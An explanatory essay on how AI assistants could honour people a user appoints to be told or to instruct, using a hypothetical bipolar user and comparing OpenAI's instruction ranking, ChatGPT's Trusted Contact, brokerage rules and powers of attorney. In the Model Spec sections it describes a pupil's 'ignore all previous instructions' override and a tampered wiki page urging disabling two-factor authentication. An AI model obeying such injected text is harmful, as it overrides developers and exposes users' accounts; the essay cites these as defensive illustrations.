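# User-appointed delegates and their authority over how an AI system treats the user

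## What a user-appointed delegate is and how AI systems rank instructions

A user-appointed delegate is a person whom the user of an AI system has named to receive information about the user, or to instruct the system on how to treat the user. The system is usually an assistant built on a large language model, such as ChatGPT, which answers questions, draws on earlier conversations and can act for the user by sending messages or placing orders. People have long made such arrangements outside computing. For example, an investor might give her broker a friend's number to call if something looks wrong, and a gambler might ask his wife to keep his bank card. A delegate plays a similar role for software that the user may talk to every day, at any hour and alone.

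A person has *standing* on a matter when their word counts on it, whatever their rank. A junior bookkeeper, for example, has standing on the accounts, while the head of sales does not. An appointment can give a delegate two kinds of standing, and a delegate can have either without the other. *Standing to be told* entitles a delegate to receive stated information but gives them no power to instruct. *Standing to instruct* lets a delegate set or change how the system treats the user, within stated limits. A sister could receive an alert whenever the user starts writing through the night but have no say in what happens next, while a friend could set a monthly spending limit without ever learning what the user buys. OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature for ChatGPT gives the named person only standing to be told.

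They also go wrong in different ways. Nobody can take back a disclosure once the sister has read it. The user or the delegate can usually reverse a bad instruction, but until then it lets someone else decide how the tool responds to the user. A person might sensibly set stricter terms for one than for the other.

Every appointment has a *scope*, meaning the matters, actions and period it covers. Many also have a *trigger*, the event or finding that activates the delegate's standing or an instruction the user wrote earlier. A trigger can be a date, a doctor's letter or a pattern in the user's messages. An appointment without a trigger is in force from the day the user makes it.

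A delegate's authority comes only from the user, unlike that of other people who shape how an assistant treats someone. A parent who sets controls on a teenager's account draws authority from the law and the child's age. An employer who administers a company's ChatGPT workspace draws it from the employment contract and control of the account. A developer who builds an app on another company's model writes the instructions under which the model runs. The user can leave these people's control only by growing up, changing jobs or closing the app. Because the user grants a delegate's authority, it is easier to justify than a relative's or firm's control over an adult would be. It is also harder to enforce, because the user seems free to withdraw it at any time, including in the situation for which she appointed the delegate.

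### Nadia and Tom

Nadia has bipolar disorder, which causes periods of depression and periods of mania. Mania brings high mood, little sleep, racing plans and, often, reckless spending. While well, she writes down how her AI assistant should treat her during a manic episode and names her brother Tom as her delegate. The assistant is to tell Tom about warning signs, and Tom may limit the purchases it helps her make. If she asks to cancel any of these terms, the change takes effect only after 72 hours. Some months later, at 3 a.m., she tells the assistant that she is well and asks it to help her spend £40,000 and to remove Tom.

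Each of her terms has a counterpart in law or professional practice. Tom's right to be told about warning signs resembles that of a trusted contact, someone a firm may alert but who has no power over the account. His power to limit purchases resembles a power of attorney, in which one person authorises another to decide for them. Her written statement of how the assistant should treat her during an episode resembles an advance directive, which a patient writes for a time when she may be unable to choose. The 72-hour delay resembles a Ulysses contract, named after the hero who had his sailors tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas while the Sirens sang.

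Nadia wrote an *advance instruction* while she was well, to apply in a later situation. Her message at 3 a.m. is her *present request*. The 72-hour delay is a *self-binding clause*, an advance instruction meant to hold even if she later objects. The other terms work without this clause unless she objects, in which case they all depend on it.

The message does not show whether she is manic, because people often feel better than well during an episode but may also say so when they are well. The £40,000 might be the deposit on a flat whose seller wants an answer by morning. Tom has not given anyone instructions that night and is presumably asleep. If he never set a limit, his authority to give instructions has made no difference so far. A careful appointment would include a default spending limit that applies until he wakes.

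### The chain of command

How an assistant handles such a message depends on how its maker trained it to rank instructions. OpenAI publishes its ranking, which it calls the chain of command, in its Model Spec. These are one company's rules, and Microsoft published its own rulebook in September 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*).

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced the current version on 29 October 2026. It is the eighth, counting from May 2024, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (2026), a Japanese news report that compares it with the August 2026 version. The new text is reorganised around five values and has new rules on memory and context, but it keeps the same ranking of instructions. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found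 the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged".

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives the company's reason for ranking instructions rather than letting a capable model weigh each case on its merits: a model that chose which instructions to obey by its own view of the social good would leave OpenAI "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". The same reasoning counts against a model siding with Tom over Nadia merely because it finds Tom more sensible.

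The Model Spec of 27 October 2025 (OpenAI, 2025) ranks instructions in six levels, the lowest of which carries no authority.

| Level | Where the instruction comes from | What overrides it |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The Model Spec and the detailed policies it contains | Nothing that anyone writes in a conversation |
| System | OpenAI, through the Spec or a system message | Root rules |
| Developer | The maker of an app; some defaults in the Spec | Root and system rules; a developer can also explicitly change the defaults |
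| User | The person using the product; some defaults in the Spec | Anything higher; users and developers can also explicitly change the defaults |
| Guideline | Weak defaults in the Spec | Anything higher, even by implication |
| No authority | The model's own earlier replies, results from tools, quoted text | Not an instruction, unless an applicable one delegates authority to it |

Only an explicit instruction can override a user-level default, such as truthfulness, whereas a request can override a guideline implicitly. For example, a user who asks the AI to talk like a realistic pirate lifts the guideline against swearing without mentioning swearing.

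Before answering, the model collects every candidate instruction from the Spec and from the unquoted plain text of system, developer and user messages. It assigns each instruction a level based on where it appears. It then discards any instruction that conflicts with the wording or evident purpose of a higher-level one, any that a later message at the same level contradicts, overrides or otherwise makes irrelevant, and any that looks like a mistake. It follows the remaining instructions.

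### What happens to Nadia's terms

Suppose Nadia's terms exist only as a message she typed in the spring. That message has user authority, and so does the one she types at 3 a.m. The two conflict, so the later message replaces the earlier one, including its 72-hour clause. Even a promise to disregard later messages can be overridden by a later message, because both have the same authority.

The terms still offer some protection at that level. If Nadia had asked for help with an expensive purchase without mentioning Tom, the assistant might have been unsure whether she meant to set her terms aside. In doubtful cases, OpenAI tells the model to lean towards treating earlier context as still relevant, taking into account factors such as the time between messages. The model may also push back politely when a request seems to go against the user's interests, as long as it respects the user's final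 decision. A user-level promise therefore protects Nadia from forgetting what she wanted, but not from changing her mind, which is what she feared.

The 2026 version contains an example close to her case. According to 日本時事新聞, a user who earlier asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse now asks it to order a lava cake. Ordering it straight away counts as a violation because that makes the earlier request pointless, and flatly refusing also counts as one because that gives the request too much weight. In the approved reply, the model asks whether this is an intended exception or whether the user would like to wait a little before deciding.

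Asking a question seems about right when the choice is about a pudding, but it gives little protection when £40,000 is at stake at 3 a.m. Nadia can answer in two seconds, and if she is manic she will answer with complete conviction. The example shows that OpenAI wants its models to treat an ordinary advance instruction as a reason to ask a question. It does not cover a user who foresaw both the question and her own answer, and asked in advance that the answer not count for three days.

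Another passage of the new Spec covers people who might regret a choice on reflection, such as someone about to send an angry email. The model can raise the likely regret, but in the passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI tells it not to act on a guess about the user's later choice as though the user had already made it. That rules out an assistant that blocks the purchase because it predicts Nadia will regret it. An assistant that honours Nadia's terms is instead following a decision she made in writing months before, though whether a decision made in the spring should bind her in the autumn is a hard question.

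Terms set in a conversation can also be lost by accident. When a ChatGPT conversation outgrows what the model can process, the product cuts the history down, favouring the newest and most relevant parts, and the user may not know what was removed. Nadia's terms could disappear from the model's context even if she never sent a 3 a.m. message. Saved memories and custom instructions would help preserve the terms, but they would not prevent her from revoking them if she can edit them freely.

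### Tom's words

OpenAI's chain of command has no role for Tom. Every message has one of five roles (system, developer, user, assistant or tool), which the application assigns, not the model. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) relays the company's similar division of responsibilities, in which OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct applications within them, and users direct the work. If Tom borrows Nadia's phone and types a spending limit, it arrives as a user message, as if she had written it. His email counts as quoted text if she pastes it in, or as a tool result if the assistant reads it through a mail tool, and neither has any authority by default.

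Tom's emails can acquire some authority, because the rule on quoted text makes an exception when an applicable instruction of higher rank delegates authority to that text. If Nadia writes "follow whatever limit Tom sets in his emails", his limit would ordinarily hold because of her instruction. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record a further clarification from October 2025 that the model may sometimes treat relevant tool results as having implicit authority, where this fits the user's intent and avoids unintended side effects. This is the closest the published rules come to letting a user appoint a delegate.

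But Tom's authority lasts only as long as the instruction that granted it. When Nadia writes at 3 a.m. that she wants him removed, his emails are again text that the assistant may read but need not follow. An impostor can also exploit Tom's authority. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks the model to carry out the security procedures on a company wiki, but an attacker has altered the page so that it calls for switching off two-factor authentication and giving outside accounts administrator rights. The model should stop and check with the user. The assistant should be just as suspicious of an email in Tom's name that asks it to move Nadia's savings. Checking is awkward in this case because the user is Nadia, who may be ill.

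### Storing the terms higher up

For the terms to last through the night, someone has to store them above user level. The root level can't be used, because root rules come only from the Model Spec. OpenAI could use the system level, where it already varies its rules by product and by user characteristics such as age. Any company that builds an app on OpenAI's models could use the developer level.

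In OpenAI's tutoring example, the developer's message tells the model to act as a mathematics tutor for a ninth-grade pupil and to give hints, never the full solution. The pupil has to find the sides of a rectangular garden that is 3 metres longer than it is wide and covers 40 square metres. The pupil tells the model to ignore all previous instructions and solve the problem step by step. The model follows the developer's rule if it keeps tutoring and invites the pupil to turn the description into an equation, and breaks the rule if it starts working out the answer. The developer's instruction takes precedence even though the pupil's came later, because a later message overrides an earlier one only when both have the same level of authority.

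Like the tutor's rule, Nadia's terms are in a developer message. Her budgeting app includes them there, along with the limit Tom has set. Her request for help with £40,000 conflicts with this higher instruction, so the assistant does not act on it. Her request to remove Tom starts a three-day wait, and he is removed if she still wants that when it ends.

The mechanism exists, but an instruction's rank depends on who supplied it, not why. A developer's rule that carries out Nadia's own considered wish has the same rank as a developer's rule against mentioning a competitor's products, which is another of OpenAI's examples. Users usually cannot see developer messages, and OpenAI warns that a user's goals may not align with the developer's. To bind herself through Tom, Nadia therefore has to trust the app's maker to copy her terms faithfully, run the clock honestly and delete the terms when time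 runs out. She chose Tom, but the maker holds its rank whether or not she appointed it to anything. OpenAI defends the wide latitude it gives developers by arguing that those who restrict users too much will lose customers in an open market. That is a fair point about tutoring apps, but it is less reassuring to a customer in the middle of a 72-hour lock who cannot tell whether the lock is still the one she asked for.

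A developer could also build the delay outside the model. OpenAI stresses that the Spec describes the model and not the whole product, which has other layers around it. A payment tool could reject any sum over Tom's limit without ranking his instructions against Nadia's, and she could not talk it into an exception. That may be the more reliable design for money, but it can't enforce terms about conversation, such as a request that the assistant stop encouraging new business plans. Those terms depend on the model's behavior. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, so only tests can show how they treat a named delegate in practice.

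### Agreed limits and unasked messages

Two further rules in the October 2025 text are relevant to Tom's position. The first concerns what OpenAI calls the scope of autonomy, meaning what the assistant may do by itself, not the scope of a delegate's appointment. Before a long task, the user and the assistant agree on which sub-goals it may pursue, what it may spend and when it must stop to ask. In OpenAI's example, the assistant is arranging a business trip to London. It proposes a budget of $4,000 and 24 hours to finish the bookings, then waits for approval. OpenAI suggests recording such limits in a structured format, with fields for the maximum cost and the latest time. Every scope must include a timer, and when it runs out the assistant stops until someone confirms a new scope.

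Tom's limit could go in the field for maximum cost, but Nadia could still raise it whenever she liked, because only the original user or developer can approve a change and she is the original user. Tom could not raise it for her in an emergency unless she had given him that power. The rule restrains only the assistant, which must keep to the agreed scope even when stepping outside it seems to be in the user's best interest, a stricter duty than most human helpers accept. OpenAI's separate rule on side effects does not help either, because it guards against costs the user did not foresee, and Nadia is asking for this one outright.

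The other rule, which concerns contact with third parties, is that the assistant should not pursue goals that its instructions neither state nor logically imply. For example, OpenAI says that if a user is having difficulty with a colleague or classmate, the assistant can suggest ways to approach that person but must never message them on its own initiative. The 2026 version also limits what the assistant reveals when it does write to someone. Loupia (2026), in *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, gives the example of a user who wants to tell colleagues about a change of restaurant. ChatGPT should write the message without mentioning the pregnancy that the user confided in another chat.

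Under these rules, being a well-meaning relative does not entitle Tom to a warning. Without Nadia's advance instruction, the assistant would not write to him, however alarming her messages became. If she has given that instruction, warning Tom is a task she has set, and the warning should include only the signs she agreed to share. But if the instruction is only a user message, her 3 a.m. demand to remove Tom cancels both the spending limit and the warning, so he would not be told in the very situation he was appointed for.

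## Trusted contacts: a person who is told but does not decide

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) announced on 7 May that an adult user can name someone whom the company may alert if the user seems to be at risk of suicide. Unlike Tom's warning, this alert does not depend on a message to the model. Customers of American stockbrokers have been able to name a trusted contact since 2018, so finance offers some evidence on how well the role works.

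### From invitation to alert

The user enters the contact's name, email address and preferably phone number in ChatGPT's settings. Each account can have one contact, who must be at least 18 (19 in South Korea). ChatGPT sends the person an invitation explaining the role, and the feature stays off unless they accept within a week. If they decline or do not answer, the user can choose someone else. The feature works only on personal accounts, not in ChatGPT workspaces run by an employer.

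Once the contact has accepted, automated systems monitor the user's conversations for talk of suicide that suggests a serious safety concern. When they detect it, ChatGPT first tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with the contact. A small team of trained people then reviews the case, and OpenAI aims to finish this review in under an hour. If the reviewers find a serious safety concern, ChatGPT sends the contact a short notice by email, text message, WhatsApp or the app.

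In *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, its help page for the feature, OpenAI promises that a conversation goes to the reviewers only after the user has seen the warning. Nobody reports on her without her knowledge, and she can call her brother before OpenAI notifies him. She can also use that time to stop talking to ChatGPT or to remove him as her trusted contact.

OpenAI tells the contact only the general reason for the notice, that suicide came up in a worrying way, and asks them to check in. It doesn't include quotations or a transcript. In its sample notice, the company adds that the system may have misread the conversation and that the contact is not responsible for keeping the user safe. It also warns users that the feature is not an emergency service. At launch, OpenAI described the trigger as talk of self-harm, but its help page now refers to suicide. If the reviewers apply the newer wording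 literally, the contact would not be notified about a user who cuts herself without wanting to die.

### Tom as a trusted contact

If Nadia had named Tom as a trusted contact, he could not set a spending limit, read her chats or tell the model to stop encouraging her plans. If he received a notice, he could only do what any brother might do, such as phone her or drive over.

He would also hear nothing about the £40,000, because the monitoring systems look for talk of suicide, and a manic user who has never felt better and wants to buy a flat wouldn't mention it. The feature might help Nadia when she is depressed, but she wrote her terms for mania.

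She cannot talk the chatbot out of this arrangement, as she could with the message she typed in the spring, because the monitoring and the review take place outside the model. She can still open the settings, select "Remove" and confirm, even in the middle of a crisis, and OpenAI imposes no waiting period. Immediate removal protects a user whose contact turns out to be controlling or abusive. OpenAI's instructions leave open whether removing Tom after the warning appears would stop a notice already under review.

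According to OpenAI's *Adding and managing a trusted contact*, a contact who is removed receives a brief message saying that the user has removed them. A brother who knows Nadia's history might ring her if he got that message at 3 a.m. Someone who knew less would probably assume that she had picked another friend.

The contact can decline an invitation with a click, after which the same user cannot invite him again. Leaving after he has accepted takes longer, because he has to write to OpenAI's support staff, and OpenAI's *Declining or removing yourself as a trusted contact* says his removal may take up to a week. To change his phone number, the user has to remove him, add him again and wait for him to accept, and she has no trusted contact until he does.

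Chatbot companies built alerts for minors first. heise online's *ChatGPT introduces optional trusted contact for mental health crises* traces the adult version to protections for young people that OpenAI introduced in September 2025, after the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued the company. OpenAI rejected their accusations. Meta followed with parental alerts in July 2026, according to ABC News' *Meta says it will alert parents if teen AI chats suggest suicide* (2026). Mangalam's *Meta AI will bring parents into the loop when teens mention self-harm* (2026) reports that people also review those conversations. However, teenagers do not appoint their parents, so the parents who receive these alerts are not user-appointed delegates.

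### Finding out that the feature exists

A trusted contact can help only if the user has named one. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) describes a small test by reporters at the American public radio network in September. The reporter Rhitu Chatterjee used ChatGPT but had never seen a prompt about trusted contacts, and nor had her editor or several other users they asked. A colleague who had never used the product then opened an account. The app prompted her to pick a voice but did not mention contacts. When she asked the chatbot about the feature, it suggested that she was thinking of another app, and it recognised the feature only after Chatterjee insisted.

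OpenAI's spokesperson, Gaby Raila, told NPR that the feature did not yet work in voice conversations, which may explain some of the confusion. Raila said the chatbot "may" suggest naming a contact when a user shows suicidal thoughts and significant distress in a text chat. That suggestion may come too late to help in the current crisis, because the contact must first see the invitation and accept it. Raila also reported "good adoption" but gave no figures.

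The experience of a handful of journalists shows that a new user could join in September without hearing of the feature, though the sample is too small to show how common this was. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that ideally every user would be offered the feature before any emergency.

The other two clinicians differed more over whom the feature would reach. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention charity, tried the set-up and found it simple, though she thought it might be harder for someone very upset. In focus groups held by her organisation, people who live with suicidal thoughts or have survived an attempt wanted an option like this that they could set up while thinking clearly. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic in Alabama, was less sure. She said that people seriously considering suicide often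 believe they are a burden, and that those who have never told anyone may ignore a chatbot's suggestion to name a contact. She doubted that a chatbot could help someone work out whom to name, as a trained clinician can. She still saw the feature as another chance to connect people with human support.

Both may be right, but about different people. Whiteside's participants already attend peer support groups, so they have told someone. If they are typical of those who sign up, the feature will mostly add support for people who already have some.

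### The trusted contact in a brokerage account

FINRA is the not-for-profit body that writes rules for American brokerage firms, under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Its rule *4512. Customer Account Information* requires a firm to make reasonable efforts to obtain the name of an adult whom it may contact about a customer's account. Customers can still open an account without naming anyone. FINRA confirmed in guidance posted in November 2026 that asking for the name on the application form counts as a reasonable effort.

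When the account opens, the firm must tell the customer in writing that it may discuss these topics with the contact: possible financial exploitation, the customer's current contact details, her health, and the identity of any guardian, executor, trustee or holder of a power of attorney. FINRA gives examples in which a firm calls the contact because it has repeatedly failed to reach the customer or suspects dementia.

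This scope is much broader than OpenAI's single subject, and the trigger is looser, since a broker's worry can be enough. The rule does not require the firm to warn the customer before each call or the contact to have agreed to the role. But the contact has no more power than a ChatGPT trusted contact. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-02* stresses that naming someone gives that person no authority to trade or make decisions about the account.

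The firm can, however, act on its own judgement. Under FINRA's *2165. Financial Exploitation of Specified Adults*, it may, but need not, hold a payment or trade if it reasonably believes that someone is exploiting, or will try to exploit, the customer. The customer must be 65 or older, or an adult with an impairment that leaves her unable to protect her own interests. The firm must start an internal review at once, and within two business days it must tell the trusted contact and everyone authorised to use the account, except anyone it suspects. Legitimate payments, such as regular bills, must still go through. The hold ends after 15 business days, but the firm can add 10 if its review supports the suspicion, and 30 more if it has also reported the matter to a state regulator, another competent agency or a court, for a total of 55.

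If Nadia had asked an American broker for her £40,000, the firm could have phoned Tom to ask about her health. But it could not have used this rule to hold the money just because she was manic, since the rule requires a suspicion that someone is exploiting her. FINRA considered extending the rule to customers whose capacity has declined but whom nobody is exploiting. In early 2026 it concluded that it had received too few comments on the point to decide, so the rule still does not cover them.

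In August, FINRA (2026) filed proposals with the SEC that would let firms delay a transaction for up to 10 business days when they suspect fraud against a customer of any age. The proposals would also raise the limit on holds for older and impaired customers from 55 business days to 145. The comment period ran until 30 September, according to FINRA's *SEC Greenlights Rule Change on Bulk Investment Adviser Orders Approval*, and the limit is still 55 business days in the November guidance. Chris Iacovella, who heads the trade group ASA, objects in InvestmentNews' *FINRA eyes fraud 'speed bump' rule doubling hold to 10 business days* that firms should be able to step in when they see warning signs, but without "months-long freezes" for investors who have done nothing wrong.

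### Uptake and effect in finance

In a 2024 survey cited in FINRA's notice, 42% of investors said they had authorised a trusted contact, up from 38% in 2021, while 53% said they had not. Of the investors without a contact, 81% did not recall anyone asking them to name one, and 49% said they would be willing to. If everyone willing to name a contact did so, the total would rise to about two thirds. Some investors without a contact had probably skipped the question on a form, and saying yes in a survey is easier than choosing a person. Still, being asked appears to matter a good deal, so the missing prompt in NPR's test looks like a serious omission.

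FINRA also proposes to let firms use the term "emergency contact". SIFMA (2026), a trade association for the securities industry, supports the change because customers will understand the term more easily. OpenAI may find it harder to persuade people to name a contact, because letting a chatbot company tell your daughter that you have talked about suicide is a bigger step than letting a broker call her about an odd transfer.

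There is reasonable evidence that the brokers' powers reduce abuse. In *Deputizing Financial Institutions to Fight Elder Abuse*, Carlin, Umar and Yi studied state laws that let financial professionals call a trusted contact and halt suspicious payments. American states passed these laws at different times, which allowed the researchers to estimate their effect. In counties where the laws applied, elder financial abuse fell by 0.3 cases a month by the second year and by 0.6 by the fourth. The larger fall is modest compared with the ordinary variation in the figures, at 15% of a standard deviation.

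A fall in reported abuse is hard to interpret when the people who report it also hold the new powers. Rice Business, where two of the three researchers work, points out that advisers have less need to report abuse when they act early. A later version of the study, Carlin, Umar and Yi (2022), found that reports by financial professionals to the Treasury fell, and so did financial crimes against older people in FBI data. The FBI figures matter more because they make a real decline more likely. The researchers also looked for misuse of the new powers and found no rise in customer complaints or in regulatory action against advisers.

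None of this evidence separates the effect of calling a contact from the effect of holding a payment, because the laws introduced both together. The laws' effect was stronger where older people were more isolated. Isolated people presumably have the fewest friends to name, so much of the effect may have come from the adviser's attention and the power to stop a payment. But a single phone call may do the most good for someone whom nobody else visits. FINRA found its protections for older investors helpful and effective in a review it began in 2019, but it was judging its own rules.

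### How many alerts would be right

A broker who questions a transfer can see the amount and the recipient, but ChatGPT's monitoring systems have only what the user types. They have to find the few users in danger among a very large number who are not. OpenAI concedes that a notice may not reflect what someone is experiencing, but its launch post gives no error rates, so the following example uses assumed rates to show what to expect.

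This example assumes that 100,000 users have a trusted contact and that 0.15% of them, or 150 people, are at serious risk in a given week. (NPR estimates that more than a million people discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT each week, which is also a small fraction of one per cent of its users, though discussing suicide is not the same as being at risk of it.) It also assumes a detector that flags 90% of those at risk (its sensitivity) and ignores 99% of everyone else (its specificity), and human reviewers who pass on 90% of the true alerts and 5% of the false ones.

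| Stage | People at risk | People not at risk | Share who are at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 150 | 99,850 | 0.15% |
| Flagged by the detector | 135 | about 999 | 12% |
| Notice sent after review | about 122 | about 50 | 71% |

About seven in eight of the detector's alerts are wrong. It catches 90% of the people at risk and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else, but so many more people are not at risk that the false alerts far outnumber the correct ones. Human review raises the share of correct alerts to about 71%. The detector misses 15 people at risk and the reviewers wrongly dismiss 13 or 14 more, so nearly a fifth of those at risk get no notice.

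The 71% figure depends heavily on the assumptions. If tired reviewers let through 20% of the false alerts, only about 38% of notices would be right. With the original reviewers but a detector of 95% specificity, the figure would be 33%. With the original detector and reviewers, it would be 96% if users who name a contact were ten times as likely to be at risk, which is possible because people who have been suicidal have the most reason to sign up. Following Wilcox's advice to offer the feature to everyone would cover more people in danger, but it would also enrol many who are not, so a larger share of the notices would probably be mistaken.

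ChatGPT warns the user before the review, so all of the roughly 1,134 people whom the detector flags learn that their contact may hear about them, although reviewers send only about 171 notices. If errors fell at random, a user who is never at risk would have roughly a one in forty chance of setting off a false notice within a year at these rates. But the errors would probably be concentrated among certain users. A crime novelist, a hospice nurse or a widower writing about his wife's death would likely set off several false notices, while most people would set off none.

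### What a false notice costs

Sending notices does more good than harm when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, where *p* is the share of notices that are true, *B* is the average benefit of a true notice and *C* is the average harm of a false one. If ChatGPT notified contacts without human review, *p* would be 12%, and a true notice would have to do more than seven times as much good as a false one does harm. With the assumed review, it would have to do only about 0.4 times as much.

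A false notice can do more harm than cause an awkward phone call. If that were the only harm, and true notices sometimes saved lives, the system would easily pass either test. But a user may have to convince her frightened mother that she was researching a novel, and her mother has no transcript to check. In its sample notice, OpenAI advises contacts to call the emergency services if they fear for the user's immediate safety, so a mistake could bring police to her door. A contact who has rushed over twice for nothing may wait until morning the third time. The user may also remove him after a false notice, and then she has no contact when she needs one.

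Leaving out the transcript protects the user's privacy, but it prevents the contact from using what he knows about her. Tom might recognise from the transcript that Nadia was quoting a song. Given only a general reason, he has to assume the worst or ask her, and OpenAI wants him only to ask.

### Whether people confide less

The example also assumes that people at risk keep typing what they feel. If a third of the 150 kept quiet because they expected their contact to be told, the detector could flag only 90 people, and the reviewers would forward 81 of those cases. Notices would cover just over half of the people at risk. Those who kept quiet would also be less likely to see the chatbot's suggestion to call a helpline.

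Some people tell a chatbot what they hide from everyone else. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports on Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who died in 2024, before the feature existed. She had told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts but had not told her therapist, her parents or her best friend. Her case is a strong argument for alerting someone, since the people who might have helped did not know. But to use the feature, she would have had to name someone, quite possibly one of the people she was hiding it from. Lockman's point about feeling like a burden suggests another reason for silence, since a person who feels that way may dread a notice that makes a friend rush to help.

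The wishes of Whiteside's focus groups are evidence against a large deterrent effect, at least among people who are already open about their thoughts. The feature is also optional, which makes a large effect less likely because users who hate the idea can decline it and confide as before. Evidence from finance is only weak reassurance. Complaints did not rise after the state laws took effect, but FINRA accepts that some investors may move their money if a firm holds a payment, and it cannot estimate how many. Leaving is also easier for chatbot users, who can open another chatbot in a minute without the paperwork of moving a brokerage account.

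Deterrence is therefore probably small when people sign up and larger after a first warning, especially a mistaken one. By then the user has learned what sort of sentence triggers the system and can avoid writing it. OpenAI could check this from its records by counting how many users remove their contact, or stop talking about their mood, in the weeks after a warning.

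## Powers of attorney: a person who decides in the user's place

A broker or a chatbot company can alert Tom, but he can then only talk to his sister. A power of attorney would let him act for her, for example by paying her rent, selling her shares or, in some forms, consenting to an operation. The person who gives the power is the grantor (the principal in American law, the donor in English law). The person who receives it is her attorney or agent, who need not be a lawyer.

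The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2006) is a model statute for American states to enact. The West Virginia Legislature enacted it as its own *Uniform Power of Attorney Act*, which repeats the model's core duties for agents almost word for word. In England and Wales, people make lasting powers of attorney under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*.

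### When the power starts

An ordinary power of attorney traditionally ended when the grantor lost *capacity* (the ability to make a particular decision at a particular time), which was when her family was most likely to need it. A *durable* power continues after she loses capacity. Under the earlier American model law, the grantor had to state in the document that the power was durable. The 2006 Act makes a power durable unless the document expressly states otherwise, because its drafters assumed that most people want to avoid a court-appointed guardian. An English lasting power always includes authority to decide after the donor has lost capacity. The donor must be at least 18 and have capacity when she signs, and the document confers no authority before it is registered.

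Under the Uniform Act, a power takes effect as soon as the grantor signs it, unless she chooses a later date or event. Lawyers call a power that takes effect on a future event a *springing* power. The event is often the grantor's incapacity, and she can name someone to confirm in writing that it has happened. If she names nobody, a doctor can do it. The person she names may see her medical information and talk to her doctors to judge whether the agent's authority has begun, but gains no power over her treatment.

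The drafters prefer immediate powers because they think anyone a grantor can trust with a springing power should be trustworthy enough to hold an immediate one. Some grantors disagree, probably because they hope never to need an agent and want to keep their affairs private unless they do. In a survey of lawyers that the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws cites, 61% said their clients preferred immediate powers and 23% said their clients preferred springing ones. But 89% thought the law should allow springing powers.

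Both kinds of limit would have drawbacks for Nadia. A springing limit on her spending would need a doctor's finding, which Tom is unlikely to get at 3 a.m. She could name Tom as the person who confirms her incapacity, as the Uniform Act allows, but then he would decide when his own power begins. An immediate limit would already be in force when she typed her message, but it would also apply to every large purchase she made while well.

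### Scope and duties

A grantor can give someone authority over all her banking in one phrase. But under the Uniform Act, she must expressly authorise some of the riskiest acts, such as giving away her property, changing a trust or changing who receives an account when she dies. Under English law, the person given the power may make only reasonable gifts, either to people close to the grantor on occasions such as birthdays and weddings, or to charities she would probably have supported.

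The same caution makes sense for a delegate. If Nadia writes that Tom "can manage my assistant", he should be able to lower a spending limit, but not read her old conversations or have the assistant write to her employer unless she has explicitly added those powers.

The Uniform Act gives every agent some duties that the grantor cannot waive. He must follow the grantor's reasonable expectations as far as he knows them and otherwise act in her best interest, and he must act in good faith and stay within the authority she gave him. Unless the document says otherwise, he must also act loyally for her benefit, avoid conflicts of interest that would impair his judgement, show the competence and diligence that agents ordinarily show in similar circumstances, and keep records of the money he handles. If he breaks these rules and she loses money, he must make up the loss.

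An agent can benefit from a decision and still be loyal. Most agents are relatives who own property with the grantor or expect to inherit from her, so the Uniform Act allows such benefits as long as the agent acts carefully and in her best interest. If Tom is Nadia's heir, every purchase he blocks may leave more for him. That doesn't disqualify him, but it is a good reason for the assistant to log his instructions and let Nadia read the log. Under the Act, if a grantor asks for her agent's accounts, he has 30 days to produce them or explain why he needs longer.

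The two statutes also differ on how two agents must work together if the grantor doesn't specify. The Uniform Act lets each act alone, but the Mental Capacity Act requires them to act jointly. If Nadia named both Tom and their mother, the American rule would let their mother raise a limit that Tom had just lowered, while the English rule would require both of them to agree to any change. The American drafters generally advise naming one agent and a successor.

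### Who prevails while the grantor has capacity

A financial power gives authority to the attorney without taking any from the grantor. While Nadia has capacity, she can still pay, sell and sign for herself, and she can revoke the power. If she tells Tom she wants the flat and he thinks that is a mistake, he can argue with her or resign, but he should not use the power to obstruct her. A relative who distrusts the attorney can ask a court to review his conduct. But under the Uniform Act, the court must dismiss the case if the grantor asks, unless it finds that she lacks the capacity to revoke the power.

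Tom's spending limit is therefore unlike an attorney's usual power. An attorney can make payments for Nadia, but Tom's limit stops her assistant from helping with payments she wants to make. Even during an episode, a power of attorney alone would not let Tom stop her from using her own bank account. He would generally have to persuade the bank or a court that she lacked capacity.

Powers over health decisions work differently. Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, an attorney for personal welfare, which includes medical treatment, can make a decision only when the donor lacks the capacity to make it or the attorney reasonably believes that the donor lacks it. Even then, the attorney cannot refuse life-sustaining treatment unless the document expressly allows it. The Uniform Act excludes health-care decisions and leaves them to other state laws.

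| Power | When the attorney can act | How the attorney must decide |
|---|---|---|
| American financial power under the Uniform Act | From signing, unless the grantor chose a later trigger | By her known reasonable expectations, otherwise her best interest |
| English lasting power over property | After registration, even while she has capacity, unless the document restricts this | By her best interests |
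| English lasting power over personal welfare | After registration, and only when she lacks capacity or he reasonably believes she does | By her best interests |

The main reason for the split is probably practical. People use financial powers for convenience as well as for illness, for example so that an attorney can sign the papers for a house sale while they are abroad. A patient with capacity is normally in the room, so the doctor can ask her. Medical mistakes are also harder to correct, since a court can order an agent to repay lost money but can't undo an operation.

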